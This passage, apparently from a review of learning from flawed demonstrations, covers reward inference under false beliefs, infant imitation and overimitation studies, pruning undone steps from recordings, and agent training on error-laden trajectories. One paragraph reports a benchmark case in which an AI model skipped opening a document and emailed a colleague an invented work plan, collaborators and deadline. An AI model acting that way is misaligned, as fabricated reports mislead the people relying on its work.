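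The proof depends on a very strange person who, in each recorded situation, strongly favours the exact recorded action over almost identical ones, such as 41.37% thrust over 41.36%. The favoured range is so narrow that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but every recorded action falls within it. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover a clerk who picks from a menu of options.

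Their second result limits the damage:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / *c*) × *D*.

*D* is the gap between the model and the person, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant *c* comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which both the person and the model must satisfy. Roughly, as the reward for something increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them switch back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. The theorem also assumes that the right model would identify a single reward function, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

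The condition is stricter than the ice cream example suggests, because *c* must be above zero for every part of the reward, for each action in each situation. For example, the clerk's choice of category would have to reveal something about how much she values attaching a scan, which it doesn't. It would probably be enough for the recording as a whole to be informative about each part of the reward, and Hong and colleagues also expect weaker conditions to suffice.

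Averaging can also hide serious errors. Suppose the model predicts that the clerk will choose the correct category 95% of the time, but she always misfiles cleaning bills under "Facilities". The gap for those bills is at least 3.0, the logarithm of 20. If they make up 15 of her 200 invoices and the gap for the rest is zero, *D* is about 0.22. A model would have the same *D* if it predicted that people would choose one of two options 80% of the time and they chose it half the time. *D* alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is moderately wrong everywhere or badly wrong about one kind of bill.

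Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on *D* for particular biases, but these can be very loose. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 8 for a false belief that shifts the probabilities of outcomes by a total of only 0.01. But when they simulated people who overestimated their control over where they moved, people who undervalued distant rewards and people who were still learning the task, a small gap between model and person led to a small error in the inferred reward in each case.

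The researchers also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Its model of the player began as a near-optimal pilot, and the error in the inferred position fell steadily as the researchers mixed in more of the imitated human policy. This is encouraging, but the design made it somewhat predictable, because each change moved the model directly towards the correct one. A researcher who improves a model in another way, such as by adding habit, may leave the false beliefs as they were, and the theorem guarantees only a lower upper limit on the error if the average gap shrinks.

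### What labelled examples cost

Another option is to do without a model of the person, and so make no assumption about whether the demonstrator is careful, confused or merely pointing. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on tasks whose rewards they already know. For each task, the network receives a set of recorded demonstrations and a separate set of situations labelled with their rewards. It learns to summarise the task from the demonstrations and to predict the reward of any situation from that summary.

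They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the inferred rewards approach the best estimate the recordings allow. This holds only if new recordings come from the same kind of behaviour as the training examples.

The main tests used a simulated robot arm and demonstrations with scripted flaws, in which the arm sometimes moved at random, aimed at the wrong place or circled around a wrong position. In the demonstrations for one pick-and-place test, the arm only gestured towards the goal and never touched the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward still closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress towards the goal.

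On an earlier benchmark with simulated demonstrators on a grid, the network also matched or beat a method that first learns how demonstrators turn goals into actions and then uses this to infer goals from actions. That test used 5,000 examples and gave the network each demonstrator's complete policy, which no real recording contains.

The next table gives the share of the distance closed after demonstrations that circled a wrong position. The number of labels is the number of training tasks multiplied by the number of labels per task.

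| Training tasks × labels per task | Total labels | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 × 100 | 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 × 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 × 100 | 128,000 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 × 10,000 | 12.8 million | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward given | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Adding tasks helped more than adding labels per task, since 128,000 labels spread over 1,280 tasks gave better results than 800,000 spread over 80. But each task also came with 100 demonstrations, so the larger set of tasks had 128,000 demonstrations and the smaller set had 8,000.

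In a simulator, labelling takes almost no effort because a program calculates the rewards. A person who needed five seconds per label would take about 11 hours to make 8,000 labels and nearly nine working years to make 12.8 million. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that people could label enough data by hand for simple tasks, which seems right for reaching tasks. They leave estimated rewards, such as those based on people's preferences, to later work. When the labelled situations did not cover everything the robot might try, the network sometimes gave high rewards to the wrong outcomes, and the robot pursued them.

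Hong and colleagues need a model that closely matches the person, whereas this approach needs training examples from similar people. If the recordings came only from clerks who knew the current filing rules, the network would treat a choice of "Facilities" as what the clerk really wanted. If they included many clerks who had missed the January email, with labels for the correct category, the network could learn that a clerk who files a cleaning bill under "Facilities" is usually trying to file it correctly. Whoever wrote those labels would still have to know about the rule change, and the next change would make some of the labels wrong.

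### Language models and unstated beliefs

Large language models have learned from a great deal of text about people's aims and errors, so they might recognise a false belief without special training. *MindPower* (2025) tested models that take in images as well as text on two tasks. One was to correct a person's false belief, for instance about where an object was. The other was to work out an unstated goal and help achieve it. People did better than every model on both tasks. The models reasoned well about beliefs and goals stated in text, but much less well when they had to infer them from images, though newer models may do better.

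Giving the right help is also weak evidence that a model understood the error. A model in the *MindPower* tests could misread the opening scene and still succeed if it identified where the object ended up. Similarly, software that always suggested "Contract services" for cleaning bills would help the clerk whether she had forgotten the rule, never heard it or clicked the wrong line.

*MindHelper* (2026) builds on these tasks with a robot that watches events as they unfold. It infers a person's goal from clues such as searching for something or repeatedly failing at an action. The robot is supposed to stay silent about a false belief until the belief hinders the person. In one example, it does nothing while David is wrong about where an apple is, then fetches the apple from the refrigerator once he fails to find it. But a robot that waited for the clerk to get stuck would never step in, because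 her form accepts "Facilities" every time.

### Real errors and programmed errors

Most of the evidence for these learners comes from errors that researchers wrote themselves.

| Study | Where the errors came from | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Invented walks | Agreement with people's explanations |
| Reddy and colleagues, simulations | Programmed false beliefs | Recovery of beliefs and rewards |
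| Reddy and colleagues, Lunar Lander | 12 people | Better landings with help |
| Alanqary and colleagues | Sequences designed to show each error | Agreement with people's guesses |
| Hong and colleagues, simulations | Programmed biases | Error in the inferred reward |
| Hong and colleagues, Lunar Lander | A policy trained to imitate 10 people | Error in the inferred reward |
| Schwarzer and colleagues | Scripted flaws | Performance with the inferred reward |
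| Kim and colleagues | 99 people | Prediction of the next action |

Programmed errors are useful because the researcher knows the goal and the cause, but they often match the learner's assumptions exactly. Reddy and colleagues' learner is built on the assumption that people act almost perfectly for the physics they believe in, and their simulated user did so for a world without inertia. Recovering that belief therefore shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions about people are true. The human studies test those assumptions, but less directly. Only the second Lunar Lander study compared an inferred goal with a known one, and it used an averaged imitation of ten people instead of the people themselves. Neither Lunar Lander study established whether players misunderstood the physics or just couldn't keep up with the game.

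People who talk while they work could supply the missing information. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games whose rules players have to discover. In 144 recordings, the researchers found 15 cases in which a player accepted a false conclusion about how a game worked, and 11 in which the player later corrected it. One player thought a shape had to enter another before its length could change, then discovered that clicking its white end was enough. A learner could watch such a game without sound and try to infer the player's belief, and researchers could check its answer against what the player said.

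In the same recordings, players had not worked out the goal of the level on 57 occasions, and on 36 of those they were considering one or more possibilities. This is a problem for every learner in the table, because a learner that assumes a settled goal will infer one even when the demonstrator doesn't have one. The clerk knows what her invoices are for, but someone demonstrating unfamiliar software may be pressing buttons to find out what they do.

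## How infants and adults copy accidental and intended actions

When researchers compared computational models with people, the people only had to guess what a simulated agent wanted. Someone learning from a demonstration also has to decide which actions to copy. Psychologists have studied that decision in infants, children and adults by having an adult demonstrator fumble or do something pointless on purpose. These demonstrations are scripted, so the researchers know which actions the learner should see as accidents.

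### Spoken markers of accident

In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) tested 20 infants. An adult did two things to an object, and something interesting then happened. She said "There!" to mark some actions as intentional and "Woops!" to mark others as accidental. Each infant then had a turn at making the same thing happen. The infants copied almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental ones.

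So the words made a large difference, but the infants still copied some of the accidents. It is also unclear what the infants understood from the words. "Woops!" differs from "There!" in sound and perhaps in tone, and an infant might avoid an action that came with a discouraging noise without thinking about what the adult meant to do.

*The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a later study of young children, includes a similar task. The experimenter flaps the top of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a purple button and says "There!". A moment later the flap opens mechanically to show a fish. Children score a point if they press the button and leave the flap alone. Because the fish appears after both actions, children can't be sure from that alone which one worked. But a child who already knows what buttons are for could pass without listening to the words. To rule that out, the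 experimenter would have to swap the words for some children.

### Completing a failed attempt

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, gave forty 18-month-olds five unfamiliar objects, one at a time. One was a dumbbell that could be pulled apart, and another was a box with a recessed button that the adult pressed with a stick. Ten infants saw the adult perform the intended act three times with each object. Another ten saw him try three times and fail. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then above it. He didn't say anything about failing or look disappointed. The infant then had 20 seconds with the object.

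Infants who had seen only failed attempts performed 4.0 of the five intended acts on average, and those who had seen successes performed 3.8. Eight of the ten infants in each group performed the intended act with the first object, so they did not need several rounds to work out what to do.

Two control groups help explain the result. Infants who saw no demonstration produced 1.2 of the acts, so the toys alone did not prompt most of them. Infants who saw the adult handle each toy for the same time, without trying to do the intended act, produced 1.0, so interest in a toy an adult has just held is not enough either. Nine of the ten infants in this group copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Only 2 of the other 30 infants made any of those movements.

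In a second experiment, 60 infants watched either a person's hands or a mechanical device's pincers slip off the dumbbell. Afterwards, 60% of those who watched the person pulled it apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine. Meltzoff concludes that infants of this age understand people, but not machines, in terms of goals and intentions. However, no group saw the machine pull the dumbbell apart, so infants may be reluctant to copy a machine whether or not they think it is trying to do something.

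### Intentions or simpler cues

A failed attempt also shows how the parts of a toy fit together. When the adult drops a string of beads at the rim of a cylinder, the infant sees the beads touch the cylinder, which might be enough to suggest putting them in. Huang, Heyes and Charman, in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”* (2002), tested this idea with copies of Meltzoff's toys and two new conditions. In one, a screen hid the adult, and infants saw only how each toy looked before and after the intended act. For the box, they heard the buzzer. In the other, the adult held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and then put them back, without trying to join them. The dumbbell was already in one piece, so the adult held it still.

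The table gives the share of intended acts that infants produced within 20 seconds. Each group had ten infants.

| What the infants saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Only the start and the end | – | 48% | 39% |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48% |
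| Other handling of the toy | 20% | 25% | – |
| No demonstration | 24% | – | – |

Infants who never saw an attempt did about as well as those who saw failed ones, but the groups were so small that this is weak evidence that the attempts added nothing. The published figures for the 19-month-olds imply that the benefit of seeing failed attempts, rather than only the start and the end, could be anywhere from about −19 to +31 percentage points.

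Huang and colleagues also recorded the first thing each infant did with a toy. After a complete demonstration, the first action was the intended act about 60% of the time in both experiments. After failed attempts, it was the intended act 32% of the time in one experiment and 24% in the other. The researchers argue that infants who had worked out what the adult meant to do should have done it straight away, whereas these infants seemed to find out what the toys could do by playing with them. But an infant could know what the adult meant to do and still need a few tries, having seen only movements that don't work.

 

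They also object that nothing in the demonstration showed that the failures were accidental. As far as an infant could tell, the adult might have meant to drop the beads on the table. Yet infants copied the failure in only 6% of their first actions after seeing failed attempts. An infant might ignore the dropped beads because the adult hadn't meant to drop them, or because beads in a cylinder are more interesting.

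Bellagamba and Tomasello repeated Meltzoff's experiment in 1999 and also found that 18-month-olds completed the failed acts, but 12-month-olds seldom did. The 18-month-olds also did better after seeing failed attempts than after seeing only the finished result. Huang and colleagues point out that the infants who saw only the result had not seen how the toys looked at the start.

Either route could help a learner that watches the clerk. An unused button for attaching a scan suggests a missing step, much as an empty cylinder beside some beads does. The learner gets no such hint from the category menu, because "Facilities" and "Contract services" both fit the field.

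### Copying steps that do nothing

A visible result can also lead infants to ignore how an adult reached it. In Carpenter, Call and Tomasello's *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, an adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat. If the mouse ended up in a toy house, infants usually just put it in the house, but if there was no house, they copied the hopping.

Older children are often less selective. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed 12 young chimpanzees and a group of children aged 3 and 4 how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. An adult removed a bolt from the top and pushed a stick into the hole beneath, where it only hit a barrier. The adult then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied the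 useless steps at the top as well as the useful ones. When it was clear and they could see the barrier, they left out the useless steps. The children copied both kinds of step with either box.

Psychologists call this overimitation. *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, restricts the term to steps the learner could see were unnecessary. Copying everything done to an opaque box is just a sensible way to learn how it works. The clerk's form is more like the opaque box, since a trainee watching her can't see what a category does in the accounts.

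Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from copying useless steps. They first trained 3- to 5-year-olds to spot such steps, for instance when an adult stroked a jar with a feather before taking out a toy. The children then watched an adult use new objects and include steps that visibly did nothing. The children often still copied these steps, even under time pressure or when told directly to copy only what was necessary.

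Adults also copy useless tool actions, and *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites evidence that they do so more faithfully than preschoolers. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of such copying among children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, so a wish to please the researcher can't fully explain it, though it may raise the rates in laboratories. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that children may copy every step to show that they were paying attention, and that a playful setting gives them little reason to be efficient.

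### Why people copy them

Lyons and colleagues attribute children's copying of useless steps to a false causal belief. On their account, a child who sees an adult do something deliberately to an object automatically treats the action as part of how the object works. This would explain why warnings have so little effect. In a more flexible version of the idea, children copy everything at first and drop the useless steps with experience.

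*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* offers evidence against this account. The objects were familiar, so the children should have had few false beliefs about how they worked, yet 62% copied an unnecessary step at least once, and older children did so more often. Children who copied a step also rated it as sillier than those who didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if they copied it because of a false causal belief. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so performing the step may have made it seem sillier. False beliefs could also still explain copying with unfamiliar objects.

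Perhaps the children saw the extra step as a social norm. As Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe this explanation, the child thinks everyone ought to do the task this way and that leaving out a step is a mistake. A child can believe this and still find the step silly, much as adults go along with formalities they think are pointless.

Children may also copy because they trust the adult to have a good reason for each step. Hoehl and colleagues note that children readily treat a demonstration as a lesson, especially when the adult signals that it is meant for them. According to Medical Xpress' *Humans appear hardwired to learn by 'over-imitation'* (2007), the training by Lyons and colleagues was meant to teach children that the adult was unreliable, but they copied him anyway. This suggests that they didn't copy him because they trusted him in particular, though they may still have expected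 a demonstration in an experiment to be worth following.

Recent accounts tend to combine these explanations, and copying can be reasonable under any of them. In the earlier example with invented rates, seeing a step once favoured its being necessary by 192 to 1. At those rates, a learner who began 99% sure that a step was useless would, after seeing it once, put the odds that it was necessary at about 2 to 1. The inference fails with the puzzle box because the experimenter adds useless steps on purpose.

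The explanations matter when a learner decides which steps to leave out. The learner can drop a step that reflects a false causal belief, but dropping one that reflects a norm may be wrong even if the step doesn't affect the immediate result. For example, a company might require clerks to initial every invoice even though the form can be submitted without the initials.

### Signs of a slip and signs of confidence

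Overimitation is consistent with the infants' tendency to skip accidents, because the adult at the puzzle box meant to push the stick into the top. Children who copy that step have read the intention correctly but misjudged whether the step is useful. A mistake can mislead a learner in the same way, because the demonstrator intends the action.

Spoken markers can help to identify a slip if the recording has sound. When the clerk types 1,520 and says "woops", she has noticed that something is wrong, but she might say the same on discovering a mistake. At work, she may also say it several steps after the error, whereas the experimenters tied the word to a particular action.

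Visible effort shows more about what a person was trying to do. In Meltzoff's experiment, the stick missed to the left, to the right and above, and those misses surround the button. Three clicks around the edge of a small button on a screen would similarly suggest that the person meant to click it. Someone who forgets a scan makes no visible attempt at it, so an observer has no misses to interpret.

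The circumstances can also explain an odd action. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment from 2002 in which an adult operated a device with her head. Fourteen-month-old infants tended not to copy this if her hands were occupied. Similarly, if the clerk retypes a long reference number because pasting has stopped working, the learner need not include the retyping in the procedure.

The clerk clicks on "Facilities" without any exclamation, fumbling or awkward circumstance. If she says "there" as she clicks, the learner can be more confident that she meant to choose that category, but no more confident that it is right. None of these experiments used a demonstrator who held a false belief, but a trainee would probably copy the clerk, since people copy fluent, deliberate steps even when they can see that the steps do nothing.

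Showing learners errors along with the correct performance may not help either. In Horner and Whiten's (2007) *Learning from other’s mistakes?*, children aged 3 and 4 had to extract a reward from a tube with a trap in it. Those who saw a model's errors and successes did no better than those who saw only successes. The task was hard for all of them, so older learners might benefit more, but they would still need to recognise that the action had failed.

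## Removing undone and corrected steps from recorded demonstrations

A program that replays a recording step by step will also repeat the demonstrator's errors and corrections, such as typing 150, pressing undo and typing 510. Hirzel lists spurious steps as one reason recorded programs are hard to understand, and suggests pruning them. Pruning is easy when a step had no effect on anything that followed, but the screen doesn't always show whether it did. Removing corrections may also hurt a learner that has to recover from its own errors.

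### Four rules for deleting steps

A recorder can process the steps in order, keeping one list of actions still in effect and another of actions the demonstrator has undone.

1. When she undoes an action, move it to the second list and discard the undo command.
2. When she redoes it, move it back and discard the redo command.
3. When she replaces a value, drop the old one if nothing used it in the meantime.
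4. When a run of steps leaves everything as it was before, drop the whole run.

The first two rules follow the undo history that most software keeps. If the clerk types 150, undoes it and then redoes it, the 150 stands, and a recorder that deleted every undone action would lose it. If she types something new after an undo, most applications discard what she had undone, so the recorder should empty its second list too. The recorder must also remove an action and its undo together. If it removes only the action, the undo will reverse an earlier step whenever the program runs.

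The third rule covers corrections made without an undo command, such as selecting 1,520 and typing 1,250 over it. An action uses a value if a different value would have changed the action's result, as when someone copies or sends an amount. Compilers apply much the same test when they remove assignments that have no effect. The test must also be applied to undone actions, because someone can type a number, copy it, undo the typing and paste the number elsewhere.

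The fourth rule is the riskiest because "everything" has to include whatever a later step depends on. That means the screen, the saved data, the clipboard, what other people have received and what the demonstrator has learned. A recorder can compare two screenshots, but it can't detect what the clerk learned from a page.

A step that changes nothing in the demonstration may still belong in the program. *Characterizing PBD Systems*, a chapter by Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby in a 1993 book on programming by demonstration, describes a program that should make text bold and italic. If the text in the demonstration is already bold, the user may apply only italics, and the program will not make other text bold. The fourth rule can cause the same problem. If the clerk sets the currency to euros on a form that already shows euros, the rule deletes the step, so a later form that opens in dollars will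 stay in dollars.

### A worked example

Suppose the clerk has an invoice for 501, and the form also asks for the supplier's tax code. She records nine steps.

| Step | What she does | Can the recorder safely delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Types 150 as the amount | Yes, together with step 2 |
| 2 | Presses undo | Yes, together with step 1 |
| 3 | Types 510 | No, because step 7 sends it |
| 4 | Opens the supplier's page and reads the tax code | No, because step 6 needs the code |
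| 5 | Goes back to the form | No, because she types the code there |
| 6 | Types the tax code | No, because the form needs it |
| 7 | Sends the invoice for payment | No, because it reaches someone else |
| 8 | Reopens the invoice and changes 510 to 501 | No, because it corrects what she sent |
| 9 | Sends the invoice again | No, because it delivers the correction |

Steps 1 and 2 are safe to delete because nothing used the 150 before she removed it. The amount field is empty again, and step 3 works as before.

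Steps 4 and 5 look equally harmless in a comparison of screens, because the form shows 510 and an empty tax code both before she leaves and after she returns. If the recorder applies the fourth rule to the screen alone, it deletes the visit. The cleaned program then types the amount and a tax code, say T7, with no record of where T7 came from. The recorder will probably store T7 as a constant and enter it for every supplier.

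Replaying the program on the same invoice would not expose this fault, because T7 is the right code for that supplier. The fault might go unnoticed for weeks if the other suppliers have the same code. A better test uses an invoice from a supplier with a different code.

The recorder can also search the pages she visited for the text she typed later. If T7 appears on the supplier's page and nowhere earlier, the page is probably the source, and the program should look the code up each time. This search works even if she typed the code instead of pasting it. It fails when a visit affects a decision but supplies no text. She might open the page to check that the supplier is still approved, find that it is, and carry on. An unnecessary visit slows the program by a few seconds, while a missing one could lead it to pay a supplier the company has dropped, so the recorder should keep a visit when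 its purpose is unclear.

Deleting a step can also break the steps after it. Cypher and colleagues describe how two early systems handled changes to a program. In Pygmalion, users who changed a program had to demonstrate the rest of that branch again. SmallStar accepted any change without checking whether the later steps still made sense. Demonstrating everything again is tedious, but a recorder could at least run the cleaned program on a test copy of the form.

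### Why sending is different

The third rule does not apply when the clerk changes 510 to 501 in step 8, even though a new value replaces an old one, because the clerk had already sent the 510 in step 7. Sending the corrected invoice does not withdraw the first, so the payments office now has two versions of one invoice and, if someone has already paid the first, an overpayment of 9 to recover.

The recorder should therefore treat sending as a barrier and never pair a step before it with a step after it and remove both. The same goes for making a payment, publishing a page or permanently deleting a file. Some email programs let users undo a send by holding the message back for a few seconds. Cancelling the message before it leaves is a genuine undo, so the first rule applies. Saving to a shared system is harder to classify, because a colleague may already have read the record. A doctor who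 cancels a drug order after ten minutes, for example, can't assume that nobody has acted on it.

An example from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of how well computer-using agents recover from errors, shows how far back the fault can lie. GPT 5.5 had to open a project document, summarise it and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document, and instead wrote and sent an email with an invented work plan, collaborators and deadline. In the benchmark, the root error is at the third action, when the model could still have opened the document, and the misinformation counts as irreversible once the email has been sent.

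A program for the clerk's next invoice should still send it only once, with the right amount. To produce that program, the learner has to infer that 510 was an error, perhaps by comparing it with the paper invoice. This inference about what she meant could be wrong. If the first send went to a manager, who negotiated a discount of 9, and the second went to the payments office, both belong in the program. The recorder should therefore keep both sends in the cleaned record and ask her before merging them.

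### Undo in more than one application

To apply the first rule, the recorder must identify which action an undo reverses. Within one program, that is usually the latest action that hasn't already been undone. But each program keeps its own undo history, and some keep a separate one for each document or text field.

Suppose the clerk types 1,250 in a spreadsheet, switches to the web form to type a note, then returns to the spreadsheet and presses undo. The spreadsheet removes the 1,250, although the note is more recent. A recorder with a single list for the whole computer would delete the note and keep the number. A recorder therefore needs a separate pair of lists for each undo history, and must match each undo to the window that was active.

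An undo also affects only the program in which it is used. If the clerk copies an incorrect 1,250 from the spreadsheet into the form and then undoes the entry in the spreadsheet, the form still contains the wrong number.

The undo keystroke alone doesn't show which actions to remove from the recording, either. One undo may delete an entire number in one program and only the last digit in another. Sometimes it changes nothing, as when the SketchUp user pressed undo after trying to move an object that was fixed in place. It is safer to compare the document's contents before and after the undo and remove only the actions whose effects have gone. Where the recorder can't read the contents, it should keep the steps and mark them as uncertain.

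### When undoing is the lesson

In some demonstrations, the reversal is what the learner needs to see. Suppose the clerk records how to withdraw a duplicate invoice. She submits a test invoice, then withdraws it. The list of invoices ends up as it started, so the fourth rule deletes the whole demonstration. The rule could also delete a lesson on restoring an old version of a document, or on comparing two layouts by alternating undo and redo.

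Getting a written description of the task before cleaning the recording would usually prevent the deletion of steps that belong to the task. Showing the demonstrator which steps are marked for deletion would also help. If almost nothing is left after cleaning, the cleaning is more likely to be at fault than the demonstration.

An undo can also be a response to an action by the learning system. Cypher and colleagues mention Lantern, a 1989 system that carried out its best guess at the user's next action without asking, then checked whether the user undid it. The user never chose the guessed action, so an undo is evidence that the guess was wrong. A recorder that removed both the action and its undo would lose that evidence. Two other early systems, TELS and Eager, also treated a prediction that the user rejected as a negative example.

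### Letting the demonstrator repair the recording

Cypher and colleagues report that most systems of the early 1990s needed a perfect demonstration. They list three remedies: an undo command, automatic removal of an error along with its fix, and a way for the user to edit errors out afterwards. They also point out that corrected errors don't affect a system that uses only the finished document. Such a system would avoid the clerk's 150, but it would not learn that she had to visit the supplier's page.

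Errors are especially damaging to learners that use a version space, which is the set of all programs consistent with the demonstrations so far. Each demonstration removes the programs that are inconsistent with it. If the clerk types 1,520 for an invoice of 1,250, a strict learner rejects the right program, "type the amount on the invoice". Eventually it may have no programs left, which is called version space collapse. A collapse shows that something was inconsistent but doesn't identify the faulty demonstration.

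Chen and Weld's CHINLE (2008) let users find wrong demonstrations themselves. Fritz and Gil, in *Towards the Integration of Programming by Demonstration and Programming by Instruction*, explain that it used a description of an application's interface to generate a learning system for that application. It displayed the procedures it was considering, and users could discard single steps or add examples to support a particular procedure. According to Creswick and Novstrup (2010), in *Error-Tolerant Version Space Algebra*, users could also review the sequence of demonstrations and retract or correct the wrong ones.

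Creswick and Novstrup object that this works only if people can recognise a wrong demonstration when they see it. Their users drew rectangles to hide parts of images, and nobody could tell from a list which rectangle was one pixel out, although an error that small was enough to collapse an ordinary version space. Their learner instead keeps every program that comes within a fixed distance of the demonstration. With a tolerance of 2 pixels, a rectangle 10 pixels wide is compatible with any intended width from 8 to 12 pixels.

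This tolerance makes learning slower. In simulations, the tolerant learner needed 13 examples on average to reach an acceptable error, while ordinary version spaces needed two perfect ones. In practice, four or five were usually enough. The method also works only when a small distance between values means a small error. It would not help with the clerk's amounts, because 1,520 in place of 1,250 is a serious error and a tolerance wide enough to include both would be useless. It also would not help with category names, which have no natural distance between them.

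CHINLE's approach suits the clerk's typing slips better, but someone else would probably have to correct the outdated category. Fritz and Gil describe a system called DocWizards in which later demonstrations do not undo such edits, so a wrong edit would also persist. If a supervisor changed the category to "Contract services", the clerk's next recording would not change it back.

When people edit a demonstration may matter too. Adept, a system from the research institute SRI, originally made users finish a demonstration before editing the result. *How to Serve Soup* (Gervasio, Haines and colleagues, 2011) reports that people who tried it wanted more feedback while the system was learning and more freedom in how they worked. The new version let them alternate between demonstrating and editing. It kept a "soup" of possible procedures, applied each edit to all of them and suggested repairs where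 an edit caused problems. The paper ends with a plan to evaluate this version, so it doesn't show whether people repair more errors this way. Editing during the demonstration seems likely to help with slips, because people still remember what they meant to do.

### Removing errors from office logs

A company that records whole working days can't ask its staff to check every step. *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs* (Leno, Augusto and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for finding repeated tasks in such recordings automatically. The logs contain errors, such as a wrong value in a field, and unrelated activity, such as answering email. The method first removes actions that a later one has clearly overwritten. For example, if someone copies one field and then another without pasting in between, it removes the first copy because it had no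 effect.

The method then separates where an action took place from the data involved. It keeps "Edit the amount field" but sets aside the amount, because amounts differ from one invoice to the next. It joins the remaining actions into a graph and looks for loops, since a return to "New record" after "Submit" probably marks the start of another case. After splitting the log into cases, it searches them for frequent sequences.

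This search treats 1,520 and 1,250 as the same action, so the slip does no harm, and the few missing scans hardly affect which sequences are frequent. But when the tool later works out which values to enter, the cleaning bills will still indicate the old category.

*Robidium* describes a tool that turns such a log into a working script. One component removes redundant reading, writing and navigation by finding and replacing fixed patterns, such as filling in a wrong value and then correcting it. Another checks whether the tool can calculate each value from earlier actions. The log contains the source of the tax code if the clerk copies it, but if she reads the code and types it, the log may contain only a visit to a page where she apparently did nothing. A navigation rule could then delete that visit, leaving the tool no way to calculate the code.

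The developers tried the tool with a university team that handles admissions and scholarships. It found several routines, and the staff who did the work confirmed them. The university used a different automation platform, so the developers tested the finished scripts on logs from earlier research, where they also worked on new data. These tests suggest that the whole process can work, but they don't measure how often the cleaning rules delete a needed step.

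De Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli (2025), in *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation*, criticise most earlier methods for extracting only the set of actions in a routine, and object that researchers had not tested them on logs with the variation and occasional errors of real people. A fair test of cleaning would need such logs and an independent record of which steps were errors.

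### Wrong steps in training data for computer-using agents

Computer-using agents are AI models that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and choosing clicks and keystrokes. Developers can train them on recordings much like the clerk's, but these recordings cover a wide range of tasks, and the training doesn't produce a single program.

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released 22,625 recordings from people's own computers, averaging 18.6 steps each. Earlier projects had required every step to be correct. *OpenCUA* dropped that requirement, arguing that a model needs to see errors to learn to detect and recover from them. The people who made the recordings could still review and edit them before submitting them.

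The first stage of processing shortens each recording by merging key presses into pieces of text and reducing mouse movements to their start and end points. It then pairs each action with a screenshot from just before it. For a click, the screenshot is from before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already resting on the button would show where to click. This stage probably removes some signs of hesitation and correction. For example, a wandering mouse movement that ends in a click becomes a single click.

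A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then examines each step by checking the action and comparing the screenshots from before and after it. If the step is wrong or redundant, the model explains why, and training ignores the step. Otherwise, the model describes what the step changed. Further prompts produce written reasoning for each action, based on the earlier actions and the comments on them. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the reasoning identifies an earlier mistake before the next action corrects it.

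This differs from deleting the error. In general, a model trained by imitation tries to minimise a loss such as

loss = −Σ *m* × log π(*a* | *h*),

where *a* is the recorded action at each step, *h* is the history before it and π is the probability that the model gives to that action. The sum runs over all steps. The weight *m* is 1 for a step the model should imitate and 0 for one it should not. An action with a weight of 0 can still appear in the history of later steps.

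| Treatment of a wrong step | In the history of later steps? | Does the model learn to imitate it? | Can the model learn the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the error and its correction | No | No | No |
| Exclude only the error from the loss | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exclude the error and add an explanation | Yes | No | Yes, with a reason for it |

OpenCUA seems closest to the last row. Its results depend on how well the language model recognises errors. Comparing screenshots could reveal that a click missed its button, but not that a category went out of date in January. Excluding steps can also reproduce the tax code problem. If the language model judges the visit to the supplier's page redundant, the agent isn't trained to look up the code.

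### What a policy can learn from corrections

A policy trained only on flawless recordings has no examples of what to do after something goes wrong. Its first error puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another. This matters more in long tasks. Suppose a policy takes a wrong step 2% of the time and one unrepaired error ruins the task. It will complete 68% of 19-step tasks, about the average length in the OpenCUA recordings. If it repairs half of its errors, it will complete 83%. For 100-step tasks, it will complete 13% without repairs and 37% if it repairs half of its errors.

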